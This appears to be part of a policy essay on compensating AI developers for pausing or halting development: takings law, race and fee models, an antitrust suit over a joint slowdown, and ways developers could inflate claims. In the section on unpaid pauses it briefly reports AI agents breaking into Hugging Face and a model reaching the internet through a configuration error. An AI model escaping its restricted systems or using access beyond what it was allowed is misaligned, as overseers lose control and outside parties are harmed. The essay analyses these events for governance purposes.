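Schneier and Sanders suggest that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the stock market rejects them. They argue that these companies may never become profitable even though many people find their products useful. Public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders oppose a "golden parachute" for executives or investors, and would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service.

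They don't name a purchase price. If the government waited until the companies had collapsed, their shares might be worth almost nothing, so even paying full market value would take little money. Investors could hardly profit from building a hazardous system in the hope of selling it on these terms. If the government took over successful companies instead, it would owe their owners something close to the trillion-dollar valuations.

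Some readers of Schneier's website still called the plan a bailout. They had a point about lenders and suppliers, who might give a struggling AI company better terms if they expected the government to keep it running, as European banks did for boat owners. Refusing to pay shareholders doesn't remove this moral hazard unless the government also refuses to take on the company's debts.

Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to make useful systems instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They also want fewer competing training runs. But the laboratories would still build models, so the plan would not end hazardous development and is more a change of owner than a payment to stop.

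### When the US government might have to pay

If a court decided that a restriction was a taking of property, the government could owe developers compensation even if it never offered any. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The case is on appeal.

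In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects more claims of this kind because AI companies rely heavily on secrecy. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since no human writes them. Patents don't suit progress that comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Trade secret law covers all of these, but protection ends once the public learns the secret.

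The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register their products. For the period when the law guaranteed secrecy, the agency could not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority thought that disclosure destroyed the property completely, which is a taking in itself. The other thought that this rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* balancing test anyway.

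Both cases and Musser's article are about what a government does with a company's secrets, but a training ban doesn't reveal any. The table applies the same principles to other restrictions on a developer. Its last column is a guess, because courts have decided so few cases of this kind.

| What the government does | What the developer keeps | Likely claim for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bans larger training runs | Its current models, chips and secrets | Weak |
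| Publishes its training methods | The use of the methods, but not their secrecy | Stronger, especially if the government had promised secrecy |
| Orders it to delete a model's weights | Its chips and know-how | Uncertain, as the two judges' disagreement shows |
| Takes its chips for public use | The rest of the business | Strong |

Suppose a company has spent $2 billion on a model and a new law stops it from training a successor. The company can still sell access to the old model, so the law has not destroyed all of its property. It would have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors, under which owners usually lose. The company would have a better case if it were ordered to delete the model, because the $2 billion asset would be gone. But if the court counted the whole company as the property, the loss might again look partial.

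Governments also have defences. Musser notes that they can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and that courts have traditionally given states more freedom when they protect public health. A regulator could argue that a model about to cause a disaster resembles a house that firefighters pull down to stop a fire from spreading. The argument would be weaker for a ten-year pause or a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated.

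A developer can gain in a voluntary buyout by making its system look more dangerous, but in a takings case the same claims could support the government's emergency defence and reduce the payment to nothing. A company that had warned that its model might cause a catastrophe would struggle to argue in court that the government had no urgent reason to stop it.

A law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it includes an arbitration process for compensation claims, although the government may then have to pay some of them. In *Philip Morris*, the court struck down the whole statute because it gave companies no way to obtain compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first, with the courts as a last resort. Musser recommends similar procedures for AI.

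### A fee for cooperating

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a matchmaker that would arrange deals among rival AI companies, such as sharing data or computing power, and charge them for the extra danger. The charge is modeled on a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. The matchmaker would spend the fees on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and would not pay any company to stop.

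The proposal builds on a model of two companies racing to release a powerful system. A technology is worth *V*, and the leader pays *I* to build it. The system is safe with probability *π*, and if it is not, each company suffers damage *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. The expected returns are

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

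Suppose *V* is 30, *I* is 10, *D* is 100, *π* is 80% and *S* is 20%. The leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2. Both would be better off if nobody built the system, but each would rather lead than follow, so they race. If the other values stay the same, they race whenever *V* is above about 21, although the leader doesn't break even until *V* reaches about 47. Kapelko calls the range in between the Suicide Region.

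A deal that makes both companies more productive would bring the release forward and leave less time for safety research. The matchmaker therefore charges

fee = *λ*(1 − *π*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*

Here *λ* is the speed at which safety research removes the remaining risk, *k* is the factor by which the deal multiplies the companies' value, and *μ* is the yearly growth rate of that value. If *λ* is 0.2, another year of research lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points. If the companies' value grows by 10% a year, a deal that raises it by 10% shortens the wait by about two years in the model. The fee is then 0.04 × 100 × 2, or 8.

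Because joining is voluntary, companies will pay this fee only if they gain more than that from the deal. When two companies are worth 30 each, a 10% gain is worth 6 in total, so they refuse. When they are worth 45 each, they gain 9 and accept. A more productive deal would not change either decision, because the fee rises in proportion to the gain. But the fee also rises with the possible damage. If *D* were 200, the fee would be 16, and even two companies worth 45 each would refuse. Kapelko expects the gains to exceed the fee comfortably. That may well be true for moderate damage, but it is much less plausible for a catastrophe that would destroy far more than the companies are worth.

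The companies must also find it too expensive to arrange deals directly. Once the matchmaker has introduced them, they could avoid the fee by making the next deal without it. Kapelko argues that the threat of exclusion from later deals would deter them, because a small group of companies would expect to work together again and could easily spot a cheat.

The main theorem is that the Suicide Region disappears within a finite time if the deals continue and the research doesn't advance AI capabilities too much. In the example, *π* would have to reach about 97%. Starting from zero, safety research at the original rate would take about 17 years to get there. If the fees raised *λ* by 0.1 every year, it would take about six and a half years. In this example, the fund therefore speeds up something that would happen anyway, provided nobody releases a dangerous system first.

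That proviso is serious because the fund receives money only when companies agree to move faster. Kapelko also proves that if the funded research increases AI capabilities enough, arranging more deals can't rescue the scheme. Safety research often has this side effect. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### Giving the loser a share

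Kapelko also mentions a windfall clause, under which the company that wins the race shares its gains with the others. This is closer to paying for restraint. The table uses the same example to compare the clause with better safety research.

| | Companies start racing when *V* is above | Leader breaks even when *V* is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| Safety rises from 80% to 96.7% | 17.2 | 17.2 |
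| Follower's share rises from 20% to 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Raising the follower's share to 40% would end the harmful race without any fees or years of research. Companies would no longer want to lead unless the project was worth building. But someone would have to enforce the promise against a company that had just become extremely powerful. Kapelko prefers the matchmaker because it needs no such enforcer.

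The calculation also assumes only two companies. If every runner-up could claim part of the winnings, more companies would enter in order to come second. The clause would therefore need a closed list of eligible companies, as a buyback needs a closed fleet, but a developer outside the list could still start another race.

### A slowdown that ended up in court

An agreement among AI companies to slow down carries legal risk even if no money changes hands. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

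The plaintiffs trace most of the alleged agreement to 12 September. That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs see earlier signs of coordination in a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies. The statement said competition was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

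Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

These are only allegations, and the public statements are weak evidence of a deal to restrict development. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to give independent evaluators access to OpenAI, which falls far short of a joint limit on training. A payment would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' case. In the generic drug cases, large unexplained payments exposed the companies to antitrust liability, and a payment from one AI developer to another in return for a pause would look similar.

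Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies could start work without one, and the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Without a waiver, companies that stop together may have to pay their customers for the lost progress. A government could encourage a joint pause by removing this risk, which would cost it much less than compensating the companies. The waiver would have to be narrow, because a broad one would also let the companies raise prices while they paused.

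### Whether developers should have a price

Owners who fear losing their property may act recklessly to keep it, which is the case for protecting them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies with shareholders from all over the world should develop AGI. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Foreign investors, including rival governments, would then have a stake in the leading company's success and somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it.

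In one version of the proposal, a single company leads and buys its competitors, and the American government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. This is the closest the proposal comes to a buyout, though the company would absorb its rivals' work instead of ending it. The plan could encourage people to found AI companies in order to sell them. Under the proposal, the government could also restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, which would partly address this problem by making it harder to build a company worth buying.

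Bostrom doesn't claim that secure property rights would be enough at present to make rival countries give up their own projects. Under his proposal, the host government would keep the power to stop unsafe products and to halt the development of more advanced models. But using this power could conflict with protecting investors' property. Bostrom wants to deter expropriation as strongly as possible, using treaties and data centres in several countries. Investors might use the same protections to demand compensation after a halt, as RWE and Uniper did when they brought treaty claims over the Dutch coal ban.

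Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view of what companies should be able to demand. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they argue that a plan to prevent extinction does not count as a plan if it fails when Altman or the head of Google refuses. They would keep company leaders out of the decision because they consider most of those leaders untrustworthy and because others would continue the work if one company stopped.

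Their argument is about who decides, and they don't discuss compensation there. It counts strongly against a voluntary buyout, since a company that can refuse an offer has the veto they object to. The most reckless developer may be the least willing to sell, as the owners of the most profitable Dutch farms were. The argument is much weaker against a law that stops every developer and settles compensation afterwards. Such a law could reassure investors without letting companies decide whether to stop. Companies could still dispute the amount, and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses.

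## How an AI developer could manufacture or inflate a claim

A payer would first have to know whether a company would halt or delay the work without payment. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their most advanced work without an offer of compensation.

### Pauses without payment

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

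In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

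On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the safety work has not progressed enough by January.

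| | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks for some training, with the largest run also on hold | Growing risk from testing capable models internally | Smaller-scale training and testing |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | Security tests by AI agents |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not an incident | Smaller-scale research |

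A fund that had paid for any of these pauses would have changed nothing, because the companies stopped without being paid. It would also have struggled to find out that its payment was unnecessary. If Anthropic had told a fund in October that it would start pretraining in November unless someone paid it to wait, nobody outside the company could have disproved the claim.

Companies can also have several reasons to pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was considering a slowdown in September while it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position might postpone a training run just to serve its customers.

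Even the length of a pause can be unclear. OpenAI would not say when its August slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a Guardian report. Someone paying by the week would need both dates, and would also need to know how much of the lost time the developer made up through work that continued during the pause. In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up some of Anthropic's delay, though by no means all of it (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). If it made up two of the six weeks, a fund that paid for a six-week delay would get a four-week one.

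The costs of a pause are no easier to assess. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A company could include the cost of such monitoring in its claim for a pause, even though it would need the monitoring whenever it ran the models.

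### Why a longer halt may cost money

These pauses were short, and companies may not accept longer ones without payment. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it had to decide without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), so he would presumably not do it without being paid.

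A long halt would also leave companies with bills for computing power they ordered years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. During a six-week delay, the company can use spare chips to serve customers, but if it ordered them for several generations of better models, it may not find enough customers during a halt of several years.

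A payment for a long halt could lead a company to pause for longer than it otherwise would, though it would probably also cover some weeks when the company would have paused anyway. The company would still have to pay for its chips even if the whole industry halted.

### Two models of unpaid restraint

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each company chooses how fast to advance, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profit grows at rate *α* as it advances and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival does, so it grows at *α* − *β* if both go at full speed.

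Suppose the two companies are level with each other and with safety, and racing would carry a constant yearly risk *λ*. They do better by both keeping pace with safety than by both racing if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. If profits grow by 20% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast, the companies are better off slowing down together whenever racing carries a risk above 10% a year.

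AI companies may fail to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Slowing down works because a company that speeds up gains no lead if its rival notices at once and follows. If companies can hide their progress until they release a model, a company that secretly speeds up does gain a lead, so restraint is harder to sustain.

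A payment to slow down would be wasted in the high-risk case and might only need to be small in the intermediate one, but it could be very expensive in the low-risk case. If the risk were 5% a year and companies discounted future profits at 30% a year, with the other figures unchanged, each company would need an extra third of its profit for as long as it kept to the slower pace to do as well as it would by racing. A payment set as a share of profit would also reward companies for advancing as far as possible before the scheme began. The public might still want to pay, because the model includes only the companies' own losses and a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else.

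Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, focuses on the prize for finishing first. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, companies that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a prize worth half the total.

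In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and maximized their joint gains, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. The companies race because they are competing for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between the two scenarios. That share falls to 65% when averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, and to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is also 25% instead of 75%.

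Gan's figures also imply that a company loses far more by pausing alone than by pausing with its rivals. If only one of the three companies finishes a month later, it loses about 2.8% of what it stands to gain, nearly all of it because it is less likely to win the prize. If all three finish a month later, each loses only 0.25%. For a company that stands to gain $100 billion, the loss is $2.8 billion in the first case and $250 million in the second. Paying all three as if each had paused alone would repeat the single-exemption error from Oregon and give each company about eleven times what it lost.

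The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then made the contest just strong enough for the companies to race at that speed. The contest's importance is therefore partly assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race.

If the model is roughly right, a payment helps most when it makes finishing first less valuable. Paying one company to slow down achieves little, because its rivals slow down only partly. Paying whoever is in the lead would increase the reward for getting ahead. A standing offer that attracted new companies would also intensify the race, because in the model each company races harder when it has more competitors.

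### Six ways to a false or inflated claim

There has not yet been a compensation scheme that an AI developer could cheat. In the table, "observed" means that companies or their staff have done something similar for other reasons, and "analogous" means that people did it in one of the earlier cases.

| Route | Status | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or speeding up a project to qualify | Analogous | Rat farms in Hanoi |
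| Announcing a model that the company would have cancelled | Analogous | LEAG's claim for lignite it might never have mined |
| Overstating the danger | Conjectural | Accusations against Anthropic, unrelated to compensation |
| Retiring an obsolete model, or keeping a copy | Analogous | Old fishing boats in New England, and rats released without their tails |
| Re-forming the team in a new company | Observed | The founding of Anthropic by people who had left OpenAI |
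| Claiming forgone profit based on a private valuation | Analogous | RWE's claim for €8.7 billion |

### Projects that exist to be stopped

A developer could start a training run just to get paid for stopping it. This could cost less than buying a fishing boat to get paid for retiring it, because the boat's buyer has to pay for the whole boat, while the developer can abandon the run after a few weeks and use the chips for something else.

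Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for the cancellation of any training run with a budget of at least $3 billion. A company announces such a run and spends $200 million on the first few weeks. If it has a 30% chance of being paid, its expected payment is $300 million, so it gains $100 million on average even if it never intended to finish the run. A company with a genuine project could instead bring its start date forward to qualify. Companies can change these dates, as Anthropic did when it moved its start date back by at least six weeks for safety reasons.

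A developer could also take payment for cancelling a release that it had already decided to cancel. OpenAI's own researchers knew about the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public did. A less scrupulous company in the same position could keep its doubts private, confirm the release date and wait for an offer. If its staff kept using the model while it waited, the fund would have prolonged the hazard as well as wasted its money.

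### Who measures the danger

Developers run many of the tests that show how dangerous their models are. At present they have a reason to play down the results, since alarming ones can delay a release. A payment for stopping dangerous models would give them a reason to exaggerate the danger instead.

Critics already say that AI developers exaggerate the dangers of their systems. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was using safety fears to win favourable rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June 2026,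 days after it reportedly filed to list its shares.

The timing is weak evidence of a motive, and warning investors that a product may be catastrophic seems unlikely to help sell shares. These accusations also concern regulation and publicity, not compensation. But they show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one, even when no payment depends on the answer.

A developer could exaggerate a hazard without falsifying anything by testing a model with its safeguards off, assigning more people to find failures, or leaving a known problem unfixed until the fund had seen it. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company could cite that number as evidence that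 it is unusually careful or that its systems are unusually dangerous.

Outside checks are still limited. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's repairs when they published their findings in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but its figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

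In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company could not easily game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another as its real policy. He also thinks that developers have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A fund would face the same problem, because a company could withhold the evidence for its claim as a trade secret.

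A developer's own exposure to a disaster limits how much it can plausibly exaggerate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that expects a disaster to destroy its own business slows down without being paid. A developer that asks for money therefore has to argue that its system is very dangerous to the public but not dangerous enough to the company to make it stop anyway. That can be true of a system that helps criminals attack other people's computers, but it is much harder to argue about one that might escape the company's control and cause a global catastrophe.

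### Old models, copies and new companies

Developers regularly replace their models, so a fund that paid for retirements would attract the oldest ones first. Suppose a model earns $5 million a month, but the same chips would earn $8 million a month running its successor. The developer will switch off the old model even without payment. If it can get $100 million for deleting the weights, it will announce the retirement as a safety measure and use the chips for the new model, which may well be more dangerous.

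A developer could also take the payment and keep the model. A scrapped fishing boat cannot be used again, but a model's weights are a file, and deleting one copy leaves any others intact. Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters to protect them from theft. The same restrictions could mean that very few employees would know whether a copy remained. Even without a copy, a company that kept its training data and methods could build a similar model, probably for less than the first one cost.

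If a fund bought an AI company and closed it, the staff could start another and offer to sell that one too. Dario Amodei worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he left and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. By mid-2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Nobody had paid OpenAI or the founders to stop anything, so this was not a manufactured claim, but it shows that a team can leave one frontier developer and build another within a few years.

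### One claim, several answers

An invented example shows how much an inflated claim can exceed an honest one. A regulator stops a company halfway through training a model. The company has spent $2 billion, including $500 million on data it can reuse, so its sunk cost is $1.5 billion. Finishing would cost another $1.5 billion. The finished model would earn $6 billion after running costs if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

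The forgone profit is what the company could expect to earn by carrying on, minus what it still had to spend. At a 60% chance of success, this is 0.6 × $6 billion − $1.5 billion = $2.1 billion.

| Chance of success | Sunk cost | Expected profit from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 60% | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 90% | $1.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The sunk cost is the same in every row because the company has already spent the money. At a 20% chance of success, the company would have cancelled the model itself, so it loses nothing by being stopped. A refund of its sunk costs would still pay it $1.5 billion. Compensation for forgone profit would correctly pay it nothing, but only if it admitted how poor the model's prospects were. Each 10 percentage points the company adds to its stated chance of success raises the claim by $600 million, and the best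 evidence of the true chance is in its own test results.

The company could also ask for both amounts, which would total $3.6 billion at a 60% chance of success. This would count the same loss twice, because the company would have had to recover its $1.5 billion from the model's earnings. If the regulator also stopped the company's rivals, and the company's existing model earned an extra $1.8 billion as a result, the true loss at the same odds would be $300 million.

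Sunk costs are easier to check, but a company can inflate them by charging other projects' staff and chips to the one the regulator stopped. It could also sign long contracts with large cancellation fees. Like the banks that financed fishing boats, lenders might encourage this if they expected the government to cover the fees. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government should "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, then retracted the suggestion, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. The remark concerned financing for growth, not compensation for a halt.

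The company can claim far more if it bases the claim on its valuation. Suppose private investors pay $1 billion for 1% of the company in the example, which values the company at $100 billion. If the company says that a fifth of its value depends on the cancelled model, it can claim $20 billion, almost ten times its expected loss. The valuation may reflect hopes for models that nobody has designed yet, and a few investors can raise it. If they pay $1.2 billion for the next 1%, the valuation rises to $120 billion and the claim to $24 billion. Investors who already own much of the company might find it worthwhile to overpay by $200 million.

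Real valuations also change quickly. Anthropic was worth about 25 times as much at its stock market listing in November 2026 as it had been in mid-2025. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that it sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, and that the price fell to $73.85 on 25 November. Five days later the shares closed at $106.45, which raised the company's value by nearly $600 billion. The choice of valuation date could therefore affect the size of a claim more than anything the company had lost. OpenAI didn't even have a market price, since Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026 (*Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026)).

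### Employees who own shares

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares or options, so a pause that lowers the share price costs the staff money. Someone with 10,000 Anthropic shares at $106.45 would lose about $320,000 if the price fell by 30%. Such employees might oppose a pause, leave for a competitor or keep quiet about a problem they had found. This matters because the people who run the tests are often the first to see the danger. OpenAI's researchers did speak up about GPT-6.1 Astra, though some may have had money at stake.

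A pause need not lower the share price, however. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or that a safer model would earn more. They may also have expected the regulation he proposed to slow down Anthropic's competitors. But one day's rise is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already moved by similar amounts without a pause. The company also announced that day that its unreleased models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to encryption, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A halt of several years could have a very different effect.

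Compensating employees would reduce their reasons to resist a pause and cost much less than compensating all the shareholders. It could help most when only one company stops, because its employees could otherwise take their knowledge to a rival. If every developer stopped, employees would have fewer places to go.

Share prices fall for many reasons besides safety pauses. Suppose a scheme pays employees the difference if their shares are worth less than $100 after a safety pause, and poor sales have already cut the price to $70. A pause would now be worth $30 a share to the employees, including those who decide whether the model has passed its safety tests. The scheme is meant to stop staff from hiding danger, but it would also reward them for reporting danger whenever business was bad.

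The price may also recover after the employees have been paid. If someone had compensated Anthropic's staff for the fall from $83 to $73.85, the staff would have received $9.15 a share and, five days later, owned shares worth $106.45 each. At a private company, the payer would have no daily price to consult, and the employees' claim would depend on the same valuation that the company could inflate for its own claim.

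## Rules that keep claims from being manufactured

A payer who can't tell an honest claim from an inflated one can still set terms under which inflating a claim earns little. Each term blocks only some of the four effects (entry, scale, persistence and exaggeration), so a scheme needs several terms. Governments have tried most of these terms on factories, farms, boats or power plants, and AI developers would find their own ways around each.

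### A cut-off date that firms believe

A cut-off date keeps developers from starting hazardous projects to collect payment, because anyone who starts after it gets nothing if the authority stops them. Credits for destroying HFC-23 went only to plants that had been making refrigerant in the early 2000s, and no boom in plant construction followed.

Take again the system that costs *k* = 100 to build and would earn *v* = 60, with a *q* = 0.3 chance that the authority stops it and pays *P* = 200. Without a cut-off, the firm's expected return is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102, so it builds. If it fully believes in the cut-off, it expects no payment from a stop order, so its expected return falls to 0.7 × 60 = 42 and it does not build.

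But the firm may doubt the cut-off, as boat owners doubted that any buyback would be the last. If it thinks the government will waive the date with probability *r*, it builds when

(1 − *q*)*v* + *qrP* > *k*

To attract the firm, the chance of a waiver, *r*, has to exceed about 97% at a payment of 200, 48% at 400 and 19% at 1,000. Larger payments therefore need firmer cut-offs, and so do projects that nearly pay for themselves. If the system would earn 120 instead of 60, a 27% chance is enough at a payment of 200.

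AI firms would have good reason to expect a waiver, because the government would be most tempted to pay a newcomer whose system looked catastrophic. Parliament could make a waiver less likely by listing in law the only developers the fund may pay, so that adding a name would take a new law.

The start of an AI project is also hard to date. An Oregon landowner had a dated deed, but a company can describe a new model as the next stage of an old one. Chips are easier to date. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would register the location, type and quantity of the chips in every sizeable cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. A fund could then limit payment to registered chips. But governments would have 120 days to compile the first register, and companies could buy more chips in that time, so the cut-off would have to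 fall before the announcement.

### Baselines that go out of date

A cap based on past activity removes the incentive to expand in order to claim more money. If a scheme pays for no more than the ten machines a firm owned in some past year, buying an eleventh won't increase the firm's payment. The Dutch government used such a cap when it bought only the production rights that a farm's 2021 herd had needed.

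AI companies' stocks of chips change much faster than Dutch herds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips in the baseline year has 400,000 a year later, and the cap covers a quarter of them. The company will call this unfair, with some justification. A more recent baseline would cover more of its real investment, but also more of any chips it bought in the hope of being paid.

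A baseline measured in computing operations has a different problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer with a baseline of nine units could therefore train an equally capable model a year later with three. A fund that paid for every unit below the baseline would then pay for six units without reducing the danger. A payer can avoid this by paying only for a complete halt and using the baseline just to cap the payment.

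### Refunding what was spent

A payment equal to the sunk cost blocks entry without relying on a date. If *P* = *k*, the firm builds when

(1 − *q*)*v* + *qk* > *k*

which simplifies to *v* > *k*. This is the decision the firm would make if there were no scheme and nobody could stop it, so the refund spares investors the risk of closure without changing which projects are worth starting. The table gives the lowest earnings at which the firm builds, for several payments.

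| Payment if the authority stops the project | Firm builds if the system would earn more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 143 |
| 50 | 121 |
| 100 (the full cost) | 100 |
| 200 | 57 |

The refund leads investors to fund projects that would earn between 100 and 143, which they would not fund if projects could be stopped without payment. Some of these projects may be too dangerous to build. Refunding half the cost would keep out the less profitable ones, but investors would bear half the loss when a project is stopped.

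A refund also removes most of the incentive to exaggerate the danger. If a firm has spent 100 on a system that would earn 120, it expects 114 when the chance of a stop order is 30% and 112 when the chance is 40%, so it loses money by making the system look more dangerous. But a developer that has spent 100 and then learns that its model will earn only 60 is 40 better off with a stop order. The payer can remove that gain by paying either the money spent or an independent estimate of the model's earnings, whichever is lower.

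To deal with persistence, the payer should refund only costs that the owner has not yet recovered. The ageing plant in the earlier example stayed open at a loss of 50 a year because of a 30% chance of receiving 200. If only 100 of its cost is unrecovered, the expected payment falls to 30, so the owner closes it. Germany's constitutional court took a similar approach to the nuclear companies' spending. Models lose value much faster than reactors. If a developer writes off a $600 million training run over a year, only $300 million should be refundable after six months.

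The payer should also deduct from the payment whatever the developer can earn from its chips elsewhere. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers stop together whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They advise developers to plan which other projects would use the computing power freed by a pause. A fund could make such a plan a condition of payment, but it would still need auditors to check the bills.

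### Making sellers compete, or pay each other

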